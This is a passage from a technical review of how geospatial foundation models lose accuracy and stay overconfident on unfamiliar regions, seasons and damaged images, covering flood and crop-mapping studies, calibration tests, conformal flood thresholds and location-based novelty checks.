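EarthShift, which Doerksen and Kerner released in May 2026, is the broadest of these tests. It compares the eight GFMs with general vision models and fully supervised models, using paired datasets for 11 tasks and five types of shift. The GFMs' loss of around 20% comes from the project page; the abstract gives an average of 15–20%. The loss was similar whatever the model's architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning strategy.

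The GFMs were about as robust as the general vision models and even the fully supervised ones, meaning that they lost a similar share of their accuracy on unfamiliar scenes. A GFM can still be more accurate on those scenes than a small network. If the GFM falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and the small network from 0.70 to 0.56, both have lost a fifth, but the GFM makes the better map. The finding counts against the common hope that a model pretrained on data from the whole world will lose less accuracy on unfamiliar scenes.

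With full fine-tuning, each of the three best models came first on at least one of the five types of shift, but none came first on more than two. A model's average over all five types therefore does not show whether it is the best choice for a user who expects a change of sensor, and the 20% figure may not hold for any single type.

MMEarth-Bench isolates the effect of moving to a new continent by leaving African labels out of fine-tuning. On four of the five tasks, all eight pretrained models did worse on the African tiles than on the random test set; biomass was the exception. The models' pretraining was global, but that did not make up for the missing labels. However, Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the encoders, and they suggest that training on the rest of the world may have erased some of what the encoders had learned about Africa.

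A small network with no pretraining came fourth on the African tiles, one place ahead of Galileo, a GFM that combines many types of data. The comparison somewhat favours the small network, because the GFMs could take only the types of data they were built for. The small network received all 12 types in the benchmark, including a map of canopy height, which is a strong clue to biomass.

### Nineteen unseen floods

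In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (June 2026), Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues ran Prithvi-EO-2.0 on 19 floods from six continents, none of which overlapped in place or time with the 11 floods that supplied the labelled data for the model's head. They checked the results against two existing products. The Copernicus flood map uses Sentinel-1 radar and marks only temporary floodwater. The OPERA map uses optical images and marks all surface water, including rivers and lakes.

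| Reference map | Floods | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus (floodwater only) | 19 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| OPERA (all surface water) | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model marks far too much water compared with the first map and usually too little compared with the second. Even a perfect map of floodwater would score badly against OPERA wherever there is a large river. Prithvi's IoU for water is 0.83 on the benchmark that supplied the training data, so 0.46 is about 45% lower. But that difference also includes the effects of the Copernicus map's errors and its different definition of water, so it overstates how much accuracy falls because the scenes are unfamiliar, by an unknown amount.

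Processing mistakes can have an even larger effect. The first comparison with OPERA, for a flood in Brazil, gave precision and recall of about 5% each. After the researchers fixed misaligned grids, mismatched dates and conflicting definitions, precision rose to 82% and recall to 72%. A collapse in accuracy in a new country is therefore a reason to check the pipeline before blaming the model.

The scores also depend heavily on what the water covers. Against the Copernicus map, IoU was 52% on cropland, 45% on wetland and 41% on grassland, but only 4% under trees and 4% in built-up areas. This may be because the training data contains too few such floods or because the satellite cannot see the water.

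For forests, the sensor is the better explanation, because a closed canopy hides the water from an optical camera and adding more labels won't fix that.

It is harder to tell why accuracy is low in built-up areas. IoU there stayed between 0 and 12% for every type of flood, which the researchers blame on 30-metre pixels that mix water, roofs and shadow. But they also say that the 446 labelled images contain few or no urban floods. Radar-based flood models also fail in cities and under trees, which makes the reference map less reliable there, so an IoU of 4% may partly reflect different errors in the two maps. A further test could label urban floods from sharper images, add them to the head's training data and measure accuracy again on other cities. If IoU stayed near zero, that would show that the sensor is the cause.

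The sensor cannot explain all of the differences in accuracy. On grassland, IoU was 74% for cyclones and 3% for flash floods, with the same satellites. The flash-flood water may have drained before the satellite passed or been full of sediment, or the model may have done poorly because the training floods were mostly slow river floods.

Distance from the training floods was a poor predictor of accuracy. Libya, Mozambique and Italy do not appear in the training data, yet the model's F1 was above 0.8 in all three, where the floods covered open ground. F1 was 0.24 in Myanmar, where the flood was under cloud and among trees. The researchers conclude that land cover and cloud limit the model more than geographic novelty does. The evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because there were only 19 floods, and open ground and river floods tended to occur together.

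### Crops and the calendar

Crops are a harder case because many look alike on any one day and differ mainly in when they turn green and when farmers harvest them. The same group tested a released crop-mapping version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 at 37 sites. Its head had learned 13 classes from about 5,000 labelled samples, all in the United States. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports overall accuracy (the share of pixels classified correctly) and macro-F1, which gives rare and common crops equal weight.

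| Region | Sites | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Europe ranks last among the regions on the first measure but second on the other. In the Canadian scenes, the accuracy comes mostly from a few common land-cover classes, and the model misses most of the minor crops. Each region also has its own reference map and definitions, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

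In a second experiment, the researchers ran the model twice for the same year at each of eight sites, once with images from the growing season and once with images from outside it. Accuracy was lower with the out-of-season images at all eight. At Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 0.76 to 0.10, a larger fall than the one from the United States to Europe, and the model often stayed confident. The F1 for crops dropped to between 12% and 19% of its in-season value, while classes such as open water and natural vegetation kept 66% to 93%. Some of the apparent loss between continents may therefore come from image dates that do not fit the local growing season. If so, users could reduce the loss by choosing different dates, which is far easier than collecting labels.

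Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, tested transfer over shorter distances. In each of four US states, they fine-tuned models on one area, selected the best version on a second and tested it on a third. SpectralGPT's mean IoU over the crop classes ranged from 26% in North Carolina to 7% in California. Prithvi's was 12% in Iowa and nearly zero in California. Both models scored zero on winter wheat in every state.

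The paper attributes the low scores to regional shift, but its design cannot show that. It gives no score for the area where the models trained and has no supervised baseline, and the researchers ran each model only once. Prithvi's IoU for open water was below 12% in all four states, whereas SpectralGPT's reached 90% in North Carolina. Water does not change enough between regions to explain such low scores, so a problem with Prithvi's training or input seems more likely. The third model, SatMAE, scored 46% on Iowa's crops and 3% on Minnesota's, a gap so large that Shang and colleagues are checking whether they mixed up the class numbers. The results do show that the models almost entirely fail to identify rare crops, which an average over all 13 classes would hide.

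### Where GFMs do transfer better

The strongest evidence for GFMs comes from floods. Kaushik and colleagues compared three of them with U-Net and other networks on images of 19 floods from three satellite systems. Clay, the best of the three, had a mean IoU of 0.79 on PlanetScope images (3-metre commercial imagery) in the ordinary test and 0.72 with whole regions held out, a loss of about 9%. On Sentinel-2 images, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.66, or about 6%. Both losses are far smaller than in the 19-flood Prithvi study. In Kaushik's study, people labelled sharp images by hand, and the same team labelled every region.

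Clay beat U-Net by a modest 4% over all 19 sites. The choice of GFM can make a bigger difference. With only five training images, Clay reached 0.64 on PlanetScope, compared with 0.35 for DOFA and 0.24 for Prithvi.

In *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping*, Chang, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained weights on crop datasets from five continents. Weights pretrained on Sentinel-2 images did better than weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. This supports pretraining on the right sensor, but it does not show whether a GFM beats a model built for the task.

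*Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) tested models that predict crop yields in one half of the United States after training on the other. Models that used AlphaEarth's embeddings were consistently less accurate than those that used ordinary remote-sensing features. For mapping tillage, the result depended on the direction of transfer, and for cover crops the two kinds of input transferred about equally well.

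General vision models can also be competitive on unfamiliar regions. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) built the DSGR dataset to study shifts between regions, because places such as Africa and Oceania have so little labelled imagery. They tested recent training methods designed to help models work in new regions, and all performed about equally poorly. Ordinary training on top of CLIP, a model trained on general images and their captions, did better than the state-of-the-art methods.

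### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. EarthShift reports that GFMs lose about as large a share of their accuracy as other models do, while Kaushik and colleagues report that a GFM makes a better map of an unseen region. These findings can both be true if the GFM is more accurate on familiar scenes to begin with. Accuracy on unfamiliar scenes matters more when choosing a model, while the share lost matters more when deciding how far to trust a model's published accuracy.

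The advantage of GFMs under shift also depends on the baseline. U-Net is the usual baseline in flood studies, and the one GFMs most often beat. Against SegFormer, or a small network that receives every available type of data, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Dasgupta and Zouaidi credit the transformer architecture more than the pretraining, and their results are consistent with this, although Prithvi was pretrained on optical images and applied to radar.

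Studies also differ in whether they fine-tune the encoder. *PANGAEA* (2024), a widely used benchmark, found that GFMs do not consistently outperform supervised models. Kaushik and colleagues object that its flood test froze the encoders and trained only the decoder, whereas they fine-tuned their encoders. That could explain why their GFMs scored higher, but it is less likely to explain differences in robustness, since EarthShift found that accuracy fell by much the same amount under different fine-tuning strategies.

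*geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models under the same conditions and found that general vision models are competitive on three-colour images, while GFMs do better on tasks that use many spectral bands. The study did not test unfamiliar scenes, but its results suggest why CLIP does well in some comparisons and why GFMs may be more useful for crops or burn scars than for counting buildings.

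Many of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. In the same study, the 95% confidence intervals of any two of the ten best classification models overlapped 73% of the time on a single dataset. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) notes that the audit by Corley and colleagues also found papers reporting scores more than ten points apart for identical models on the same benchmark. Clay's 4% lead over U-Net is well within that range, but the fall from 0.76 to 0.10 at Urbana is much larger.

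Model rankings do not carry over reliably either. When Lehmann and colleagues tested frozen encoders under simulated shifts, the ranking changed in most conditions. A user therefore learns little about their own region from a leaderboard. A more useful test is to train the GFM, a U-Net and a small transformer on the same labels, leaving out one region at a time, and to report results separately for each region and land-cover type. An average IoU of 46% can combine usable maps of farmland with almost useless maps of towns.

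## Checking whether confidence falls when accuracy does

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls with it, because the user can then see which maps to distrust. On unfamiliar scenes, confidence usually falls, but by much less than accuracy. In one test on cloudy images, average accuracy dropped from 0.84 to 0.34, while average confidence probably stayed near 0.7.

Developers rarely check whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Lehmann and colleagues found that none of the 152 GFM papers collected in Corley's audit reports a calibration metric. Where the papers mention calibration, the term refers to adjusting the satellite's sensor.

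### Why a softmax head can be confident about an unfamiliar scene

Softmax raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top class gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, it gets 0.997. Doubling the length of an embedding doubles the scores in this way when the head's offset b is zero. An embedding longer than any in the training data can therefore get a higher confidence than a typical training example.

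Confidence depends on where the embedding lies relative to the boundaries between classes. With two classes, the relationship is exact:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × d))

Here d is the distance from the embedding to the boundary, and k is a constant that depends on the head's weights. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, k is 1, and the head predicts water whenever the first number is positive. In the training data, the second number always lies between −1 and 1. The embedding (3, 0) is close to many training examples and (3, 50) is far from all of them, but both are 3 units from the boundary, so the head gives both a confidence of 0.95.

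*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives similar limits for a vision transformer, the type of network behind most GFMs. In its example, any embedding at least 5.07 units from the boundaries gets a confidence of at least 0.90, and any embedding within 0.42 units gets at most 0.60. These limits hold inside and outside the region the training data spans.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains the best-known general result, which is that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 when almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. A ReLU network alternates linear steps with a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are a linear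 function of the input. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the differences between the scores keep growing.

In some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, the scores fade with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues also prove that these classifiers give all classes almost equal probability far from the data.

The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to GFMs. Pixel values have a limited range, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and transformers contain steps that are not piecewise linear. Some embeddings also have a fixed length, such as AlphaEarth's, which is always one. This keeps scores from growing without limit, but an embedding can still point in an unfamiliar direction and lie far from the decision boundary.

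Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, work out what a cautious model should report instead:

probability = P(familiar) × the model's probability + P(unfamiliar) × 1 / (number of classes)

If a flood mapper gives "water" a probability of 0.95 and the scene has an even chance of being familiar, the cautious probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.73. This formula is optimal if we assume the worst about unfamiliar inputs, but that assumption is often too pessimistic for mapping, as the earlier Saharan dunes example shows.

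Replacing the head is not enough if the encoder has already discarded what makes a scene unusual. Liu and colleagues tested this on two crescent-shaped groups of points, with a third group of unfamiliar points elsewhere. They gave a network a last layer whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. The network still remained confident far from the data, because its earlier layers had mapped the unfamiliar points close to familiar ones. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) suggests that this happened for the same reason as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, which is that training allowed the network to discard information unnecessary for its task.

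### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

The largest test of GFM calibration, by Lehmann and colleagues, covers 16 frozen encoders. Eight are GFMs, including Prithvi-EO-2.0, TerraMind, Clay and two sizes of OlmoEarth. Seven are general encoders that learned from ordinary photographs, mostly ImageNet, and the last is a baseline with random filters and no pretraining. The researchers trained heads on clean images from nine datasets, four for classification and five for segmentation, and then damaged the test images in three ways at five levels of severity:

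- Synthetic cloud and its shadow cover from about 20% of the image to all of it. The researchers used this only for classification, because one of the segmentation tasks is to find clouds.
- Sensor noise imitates a failing or badly lit detector.
- Motion blur smears the image over 3 to 21 pixels.

On clean images, the GFMs and the general encoders performed almost identically. Across the classification datasets, the GFMs averaged an accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034, while the general encoders averaged 0.839 and 0.038. The random baseline was less accurate, at 0.739, but about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.039. Good calibration on clean data therefore requires little more than training the head on similar images.

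The damaged images gave very different results:

| Damage | Severity | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, GFMs | ECE, general encoders | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Cloud | 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Cloud | 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise | 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
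| Motion blur | 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

The last column adds the average ECE of all 16 encoders to their average accuracy. This sum is an upper limit on mean confidence, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than ECE. Mean confidence was probably close to the limit, since almost every encoder was overconfident. Under heavy noise, the encoders did little better than guessing but may have reported an average confidence of around 0.7.

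The GFMs had a higher average ECE than the general encoders in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. Some encoders received more spectral bands than others, which could have contributed to the gap, but on the two datasets where every encoder received the same three colours, the gap under moderate cloud was slightly larger, at 0.44 against 0.25. The GFMs were only slightly less accurate than the general encoders on damaged images, so most of the difference in ECE must come from higher confidence.

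Individual encoders differ more than the two groups do. At cloud severity 3, ECE was 0.59 for Prithvi and about 0.50 for Clay and TerraMind, but 0.23 for Panopticon, a GFM that accepts images from any sensor. ResNet-18, a small general encoder, had a higher ECE than Panopticon, at 0.30. Swin-Tiny, another general encoder, had the lowest ECE under cloud, at 0.09, but was average under blur.

Calibration on clean images is almost useless for choosing an encoder that will be well calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked encoders by ECE and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.07 between clean images and cloud severity 3, but 0.72 between severities 3 and 5, so testing on moderately cloudy images helps predict which encoders will be overconfident under heavy cloud. Calibration was also worst when the head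 had few training labels, which is when people most often use a GFM.

The segmentation results show the same pattern, though the difference is smaller. From clean images to the strongest blur, the ECE of the GFMs rose by a factor of 4.8 on average, compared with 3.5 for the general encoders. Under the strongest noise, the factors were 8.3 for the GFMs and 7.3 for the general encoders.

### Do the embeddings change too little?

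Lehmann and colleagues suggest that GFM embeddings change too little when an image changes, so the head receives little information that would lower its confidence. Four measurements support this idea.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how much the embeddings change by comparing the arrangement of the whole set before and after the damage. It is 1 if the arrangement stays the same. CKA averaged about 0.82 for the GFMs and 0.61 for the general encoders.

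Next, they measured how far each image's embedding moved and correlated that distance with confidence. If confidence fell as damage grew, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.07 for the GFMs and −0.17 for the general encoders. The difference is statistically significant, but both correlations are weak, so confidence is a poor gauge of damage for both groups.

They then counted the images whose embedding moved more than the median, whose confidence was above 0.9 and whose label was wrong. These made up 14% of the test images for the GFMs and 6% for the general encoders. Encoders with a higher CKA tended to have a larger rise in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of damage and severity, with a median of 0.39, but only six were statistically significant, and all 15 involve the same encoders.

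The explanation seems at first to have a gap, because if the embeddings stayed where they were, the predictions would stay the same and accuracy would not collapse. But the embeddings may move without changing CKA, which subtracts the average embedding before comparing arrangements. If haze pushed every embedding the same distance in the same direction, CKA would still be 1, but many embeddings could end up well inside the wrong class, where confidence is high. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

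A high CKA is not enough to cause overconfidence. Panopticon's CKA was 0.79, close to the GFM average, but only 3% of its images were confident errors of this kind, the lowest share of any encoder. The researchers suspect that training on many sensors helped Panopticon, but they could not test this because the study included only one such encoder.

The random baseline is also evidence against any explanation based on satellite pretraining, because it has no pretraining but had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders at every cloud severity.

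The comparison between the groups has several other confounds. Developers of general encoders often blur and recolour their training images, whereas developers of masked-reconstruction GFMs mostly crop, flip and mask them, so the general encoders' training included more of this kind of damage. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Filtering cloudy images out of the pretraining data cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears under noise and blur. A proper test would pretrain the same network once on satellite images and once on photographs, with the same augmentation, and compare the results.

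### Why abstaining on low confidence stops helping

Abstaining below a fixed confidence threshold fails when confidence stays high as accuracy falls. A threshold of 0.9 lets through all the confident errors counted above. Lehmann and colleagues report that, under the heaviest cloud, the models still made predictions for nearly all images, with an average accuracy of 0.15.

A user could instead discard a fixed share of images, starting with those whose predictions are least confident. On clean images, discarding 10% raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased. Part of the decline follows from the lower accuracy itself. At an accuracy of 0.84, discarding 10% of images that are all wrong raises accuracy to 0.93. At 0.15, it raises accuracy only to 0.17, so no confidence score could have helped much. Lower accuracy doesn't explain why discarding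 images sometimes made accuracy slightly worse, as it did for TerraMind, DOFA and the larger OlmoEarth under noise. In those cases, the least confident answers were right more often than the others.

Lehmann and colleagues also report AURC, as the excess over a perfect ordering, which rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. At the average accuracies in the table, a random ordering would have an excess of about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. Dividing the first set of figures by the second gives the relative AURC, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random:

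| Images | Accuracy | Relative AURC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

These figures are rough, and probably a little low, because they use average accuracies. They suggest that confidence still carries some information about errors under heavy cloud. The researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that confidence-based abstention cannot defer confident errors.

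The test also ranks images only against others with the same level of damage. Real collections mix clear and cloudy scenes, and the cloudy ones have somewhat lower confidence on average, so confidence may predict errors better there. Even so, a user would have to discard most of the cloudy images to reach an acceptable error rate, and a cloud detector is a simpler way to do that. The usual methods for correcting confidence did not solve the problem either.

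### Why a new region is different from a damaged image

All of these results come from artificially damaged images from the same datasets. The encoders also stayed frozen, so the findings may not hold for fine-tuned models. The bigger uncertainty for mapping is whether confidence behaves the same way in a new place, where the image is sharp but the landscape is different.

In *When local gains fail to transfer*, Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026) took TESSERA and AlphaEarth embeddings from the year before each of four wildfires in Greece and Spain, and trained linear heads to predict which land would burn. When they trained the heads on the other fires instead of the one being tested, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18. It fell by only 0.06 for a head that used simple vegetation and moisture indices, so the embeddings lost most of their advantage.

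The embeddings still contained the information needed to separate burnt from unburnt land in the new region, since labels from eight blocks there, each 5 km across, gave better results than 59,000 labelled pixels from other regions. But the weights that separated burnt from unburnt land in one region were nearly orthogonal to those fitted elsewhere, so the two sets relied on almost unrelated features of the embedding.

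In such a case, the head's boundary is in the wrong place for the new region. An embedding can lie far from that boundary, and so get high confidence, without anything being wrong with the image. AUROC depends only on how the head ranks pixels, so these results do not show how often that happened.

### Direct measurements on new floods

Few studies have measured a GFM's calibration on real events or regions outside its training data, and the two clearest both use Prithvi. In *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) trained heads for small and larger versions of Prithvi-EO-2.0, with a U-Net for comparison. They tested the models on new images of the ten floods in the training data, and on a flood in Bolivia that they had left out. They then left out each of the 11 floods in turn.

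| Model | IoU, known floods | IoU, Bolivia | ECE, known floods | ECE, Bolivia | ECE, average of 11 left-out floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi Tiny, frozen | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Prithvi Tiny, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Prithvi 100M, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.016 | not tested |
| U-Net | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

The frozen model's ECE was 18 times as high in Bolivia as on the known floods, but still small. Across all 11 floods, both versions of Prithvi Tiny were better calibrated than U-Net. The collapse under artificial cloud was far worse, but the shift here was also much milder, with average IoU on the left-out floods still about 0.77.

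A low ECE over pixels can hide serious errors because most pixels are land that is easy to classify. Water made up 16% of the labelled pixels in Bolivia. If all of the frozen model's miscalibration fell on those pixels, its average error there would be about 0.23. The Tiny models also tended to give water a lower probability than its true frequency, so adding up their probabilities would probably underestimate the flooded area.

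Confidence still separated wrong pixels from correct ones well. The researchers ranked pixels by entropy, which is highest when the model gives water and land equal probability. With two classes, this is the same as ranking them from least to most confident. Entropy's AUROC for detecting wrong pixels was 0.92 to 0.94 on the known floods and 0.91 to 0.95 in Bolivia. On the known floods, 71% of the fine-tuned model's errors were in the 5.5% of pixels with the highest entropy, where confidence was below about 0.89.

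Much of that success comes from shorelines. Pixels within two pixels of the water's edge made up 7% of the total but about 70% of the errors, and model confidence is naturally low there. A score that finds shoreline errors may still miss a whole lake that the model labelled as land with high confidence. A pixel-level AUROC also does not measure whether the score can pick out the worst maps.

In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer further evidence that uncertainty scores can still rank errors in a new place. They trained a small network on images from Europe to predict the classifier's loss from an image's embedding. Its scores still ranked errors usefully on aerial images of trees in Chile and New Zealand, although they worked best when the new images had a similar resolution to the training images. These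 scores are not probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. The encoders had also learned from labels, unlike most GFMs.

### Direct measurements on crops

The off-season crop test by Kolluru and colleagues is closer to the worst case. They also recorded the US-trained model's confidence, and five of the eight sites show the pattern:

| Site | Accuracy, in season | Confidence, in season | Accuracy, off season | Confidence, off season | ECE, off season |
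|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Confidence fell at all five sites, but accuracy fell by two to almost six times as much. A user who sees mean confidence drop by 0.1 on new images should therefore allow for a much larger loss of accuracy.

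Confidence is also misleading for comparing sites. The off-season map of Kearney and the in-season map of Santa Maria have nearly the same mean confidence (0.76 and 0.75), but the Kearney map is correct for 36% of pixels and the Santa Maria map for 69%.

The in-season figures isolate the effect of place. At Comana in Romania, accuracy was 0.43 and mean confidence was 0.62, a gap of 0.19. The gap was 0.06 in Brazil and close to zero at three of the four US sites in the table. This is weak evidence that models become overconfident outside the US, because Dimmitt, a US site, had a gap of 0.11 and the regions' reference maps differ.

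The flood and crop results differ partly because water looks similar in most countries, whereas a crop model depends on the local growing season. A user mapping something that depends on season or local practice should expect worse calibration than in the flood study.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Some users need only a threshold, such as the water probability above which a pixel counts as flooded. Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, tested whether a threshold chosen on some floods works on another. Their model is a small radar network, not a GFM, but it faces the same problem. They chose the highest threshold that satisfied

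(n × average share of water missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

on n calibration images from the training floods. The rule aims to miss no more than 10% of the water in an average new image, provided that the new images resemble the calibration images.

They repeated this for ten left-out floods. In eight cases, the only threshold that satisfied the rule was zero, which marks every pixel as water. In the other two, the network missed 17% of the water in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, although Nigeria had only four test images.

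The eight zeros cannot be due to the new floods, because the researchers chose the thresholds before using any images of those floods. With 66 to 78 calibration images, the rule allows an average miss rate of just under 9%. The miss rate exceeded that limit even at a threshold of 1/512, so the network gave more than 8% of the water in the calibration images, on average, a probability below 0.002. It was almost certain that those pixels were not water, although the images showed floods it had trained on.

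A network's training objective may affect its calibration. Nisfer and colleagues trained theirs partly to maximise overlap with the true map. Farajpoor and Narimani used only cross-entropy, which directly penalises wrong probabilities, and got much better calibration. The two studies also used different satellites, so the comparison is only suggestive.

With 50 labelled images from the new flood, the rule found a threshold above zero that met the target in 24 of 30 random splits for Paraguay, but in none for India or the United States.

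### Running the check

A user can measure calibration on the same held-out scenes they use to measure accuracy. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps, recommends doing this on test areas that differ from the training areas in both location and environment, before running a model over a whole region. It also recommends checking each class separately if the map will be used to estimate areas, because ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the top-ranked class. A crop model can be well calibrated on average and still give a rare crop half the probability it should.

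With few labels, the signed gap is more reliable than ECE. If 60 of 100 scenes are right, the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.30 but not one of 0.02. In ECE, a bin with ten scenes has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Because ECE takes absolute values, these random errors do not cancel out, so even a well-calibrated model will seem miscalibrated. For segmentation, the number of separate scenes, and ideally of separate events, matters more than the number of pixels, because pixels from one image share the same weather and landscape.

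Another useful check is to apply the planned confidence threshold to familiar and unfamiliar scenes and compare coverage and risk between them. If coverage barely changes while risk rises, as it did under heavy cloud, the threshold gives no protection and the system needs a signal that does not come from the model's confidence.

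## Signals from location, terrain and land cover

A user can compare a scene's surroundings with those of the reference set without the model or the image, because public maps give the elevation, slope, land cover and rivers at any pair of coordinates. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues include this comparison in SHRUG-FM. They use physical attributes because raw pixels have too many dimensions and are hard to interpret, whereas an analyst can check a claim such as "steeper than 98% of the pretraining data".

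### From coordinates to percentiles

The first step is to look up physical attributes at the scene's coordinates. SHRUG-FM takes most of its attributes from HydroATLAS, a global database that divides the land into river basins and describes the terrain, water, snow, vegetation and land use of each. SHRUG-FM gives each scene the values of the smallest basin (level 12) that contains the scene's centre. Elevation comes from the Copernicus digital elevation model, a global map with a 30-metre grid. The user repeats the lookup for every location in the reference set, about 250,000 for SSL4EO-S12.

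The join is only approximate. The burn-scar images are about 15 km wide, so one image can span several basins. The Copernicus model also includes treetops and roofs, so a 20-metre forest on ground 5 metres above sea level appears at about 25 metres. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) used a version with forests and buildings removed. Either version can work if the elevations for the scene and the reference set come from the same one.

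The second step finds where each value falls in the reference set:

percentile of attribute j = F_j(φ_j(x))

Here φ_j(x) is the scene's value for attribute j, and F_j gives the share of reference locations (pretraining locations, in SHRUG-FM) with that value or a lower one. Suppose a user wants to map a burn scar in a coastal lowland and finds these values:

| Attribute | Scene | Reference locations at or below | Percentile |
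|---|---|---|---|
| Average elevation | 12 m | 20,000 of 250,000 | 0.08 |
| River area | 900 ha | 242,500 of 250,000 | 0.97 |
| Pasture | 2% | 75,000 of 250,000 | 0.30 |

Percentiles near 0 or 1 are unusual, so river area stands out most, followed by elevation.

Percentiles do not suit every attribute. If 70% of reference locations have no snow, a snow-free scene gets a percentile of 0.70, and no scene can score lower. Land cover is a code for one of 22 classes, so its percentile is meaningless. The share of reference locations in the same class is more useful.

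Checking more attributes also produces more false alarms. SHRUG-FM starts with 21 physical attributes. If they were independent and a user flagged any scene in the top or bottom 1% on at least one, about 35% of ordinary scenes would be flagged. The true figure is lower because many attributes are correlated, but a user should still measure the false-alarm rate on familiar scenes before choosing a cut-off.

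### Density of pretraining locations

The third step estimates how densely the pretraining locations cover the area around the scene:

density(x) = ρ̂(s(x))

Here s(x) is the scene's location and ρ̂ is a kernel density estimate, which replaces each pretraining location with a smooth bump and adds up the heights of the bumps at s(x). With Gaussian bumps, the number of locations per square kilometre is

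density = sum over pretraining locations of exp(−d² / 2h²) / (2πh²)

where d is the distance from the scene to the location and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. Suppose the lowland scene has 20 pretraining locations about 50 km away, 40 about 100 km away and 100 about 300 km away. With a bandwidth of 100 km, the density is about 685 locations per million square kilometres. Spreading 250,000 locations evenly over the world's land would give about 1,700, so this area has roughly 40% of the average coverage.

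With a bandwidth of 10 km, the same scene's density is almost zero, because no pretraining location is that close. A density score is therefore hard to interpret unless its bandwidth is given. Distances should be in kilometres rather than degrees, because a degree of longitude at 60° north is half as long as at the equator.

Nearby places are not always the most similar. Stark and colleagues tested heads on a fire at Varnavas, near Athens. With AlphaEarth embeddings, a head trained on the previous year's fire at nearby Parnitha had an AUROC of 0.740, while one trained on a fire in Tenerife, thousands of kilometres away, had 0.758. Transfer was weaker from Varnavas to Parnitha, where the TESSERA head's AUROC fell by 0.29, than from Parnitha to Varnavas. Distance cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions.

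### Ordinary on each attribute, unusual in combination

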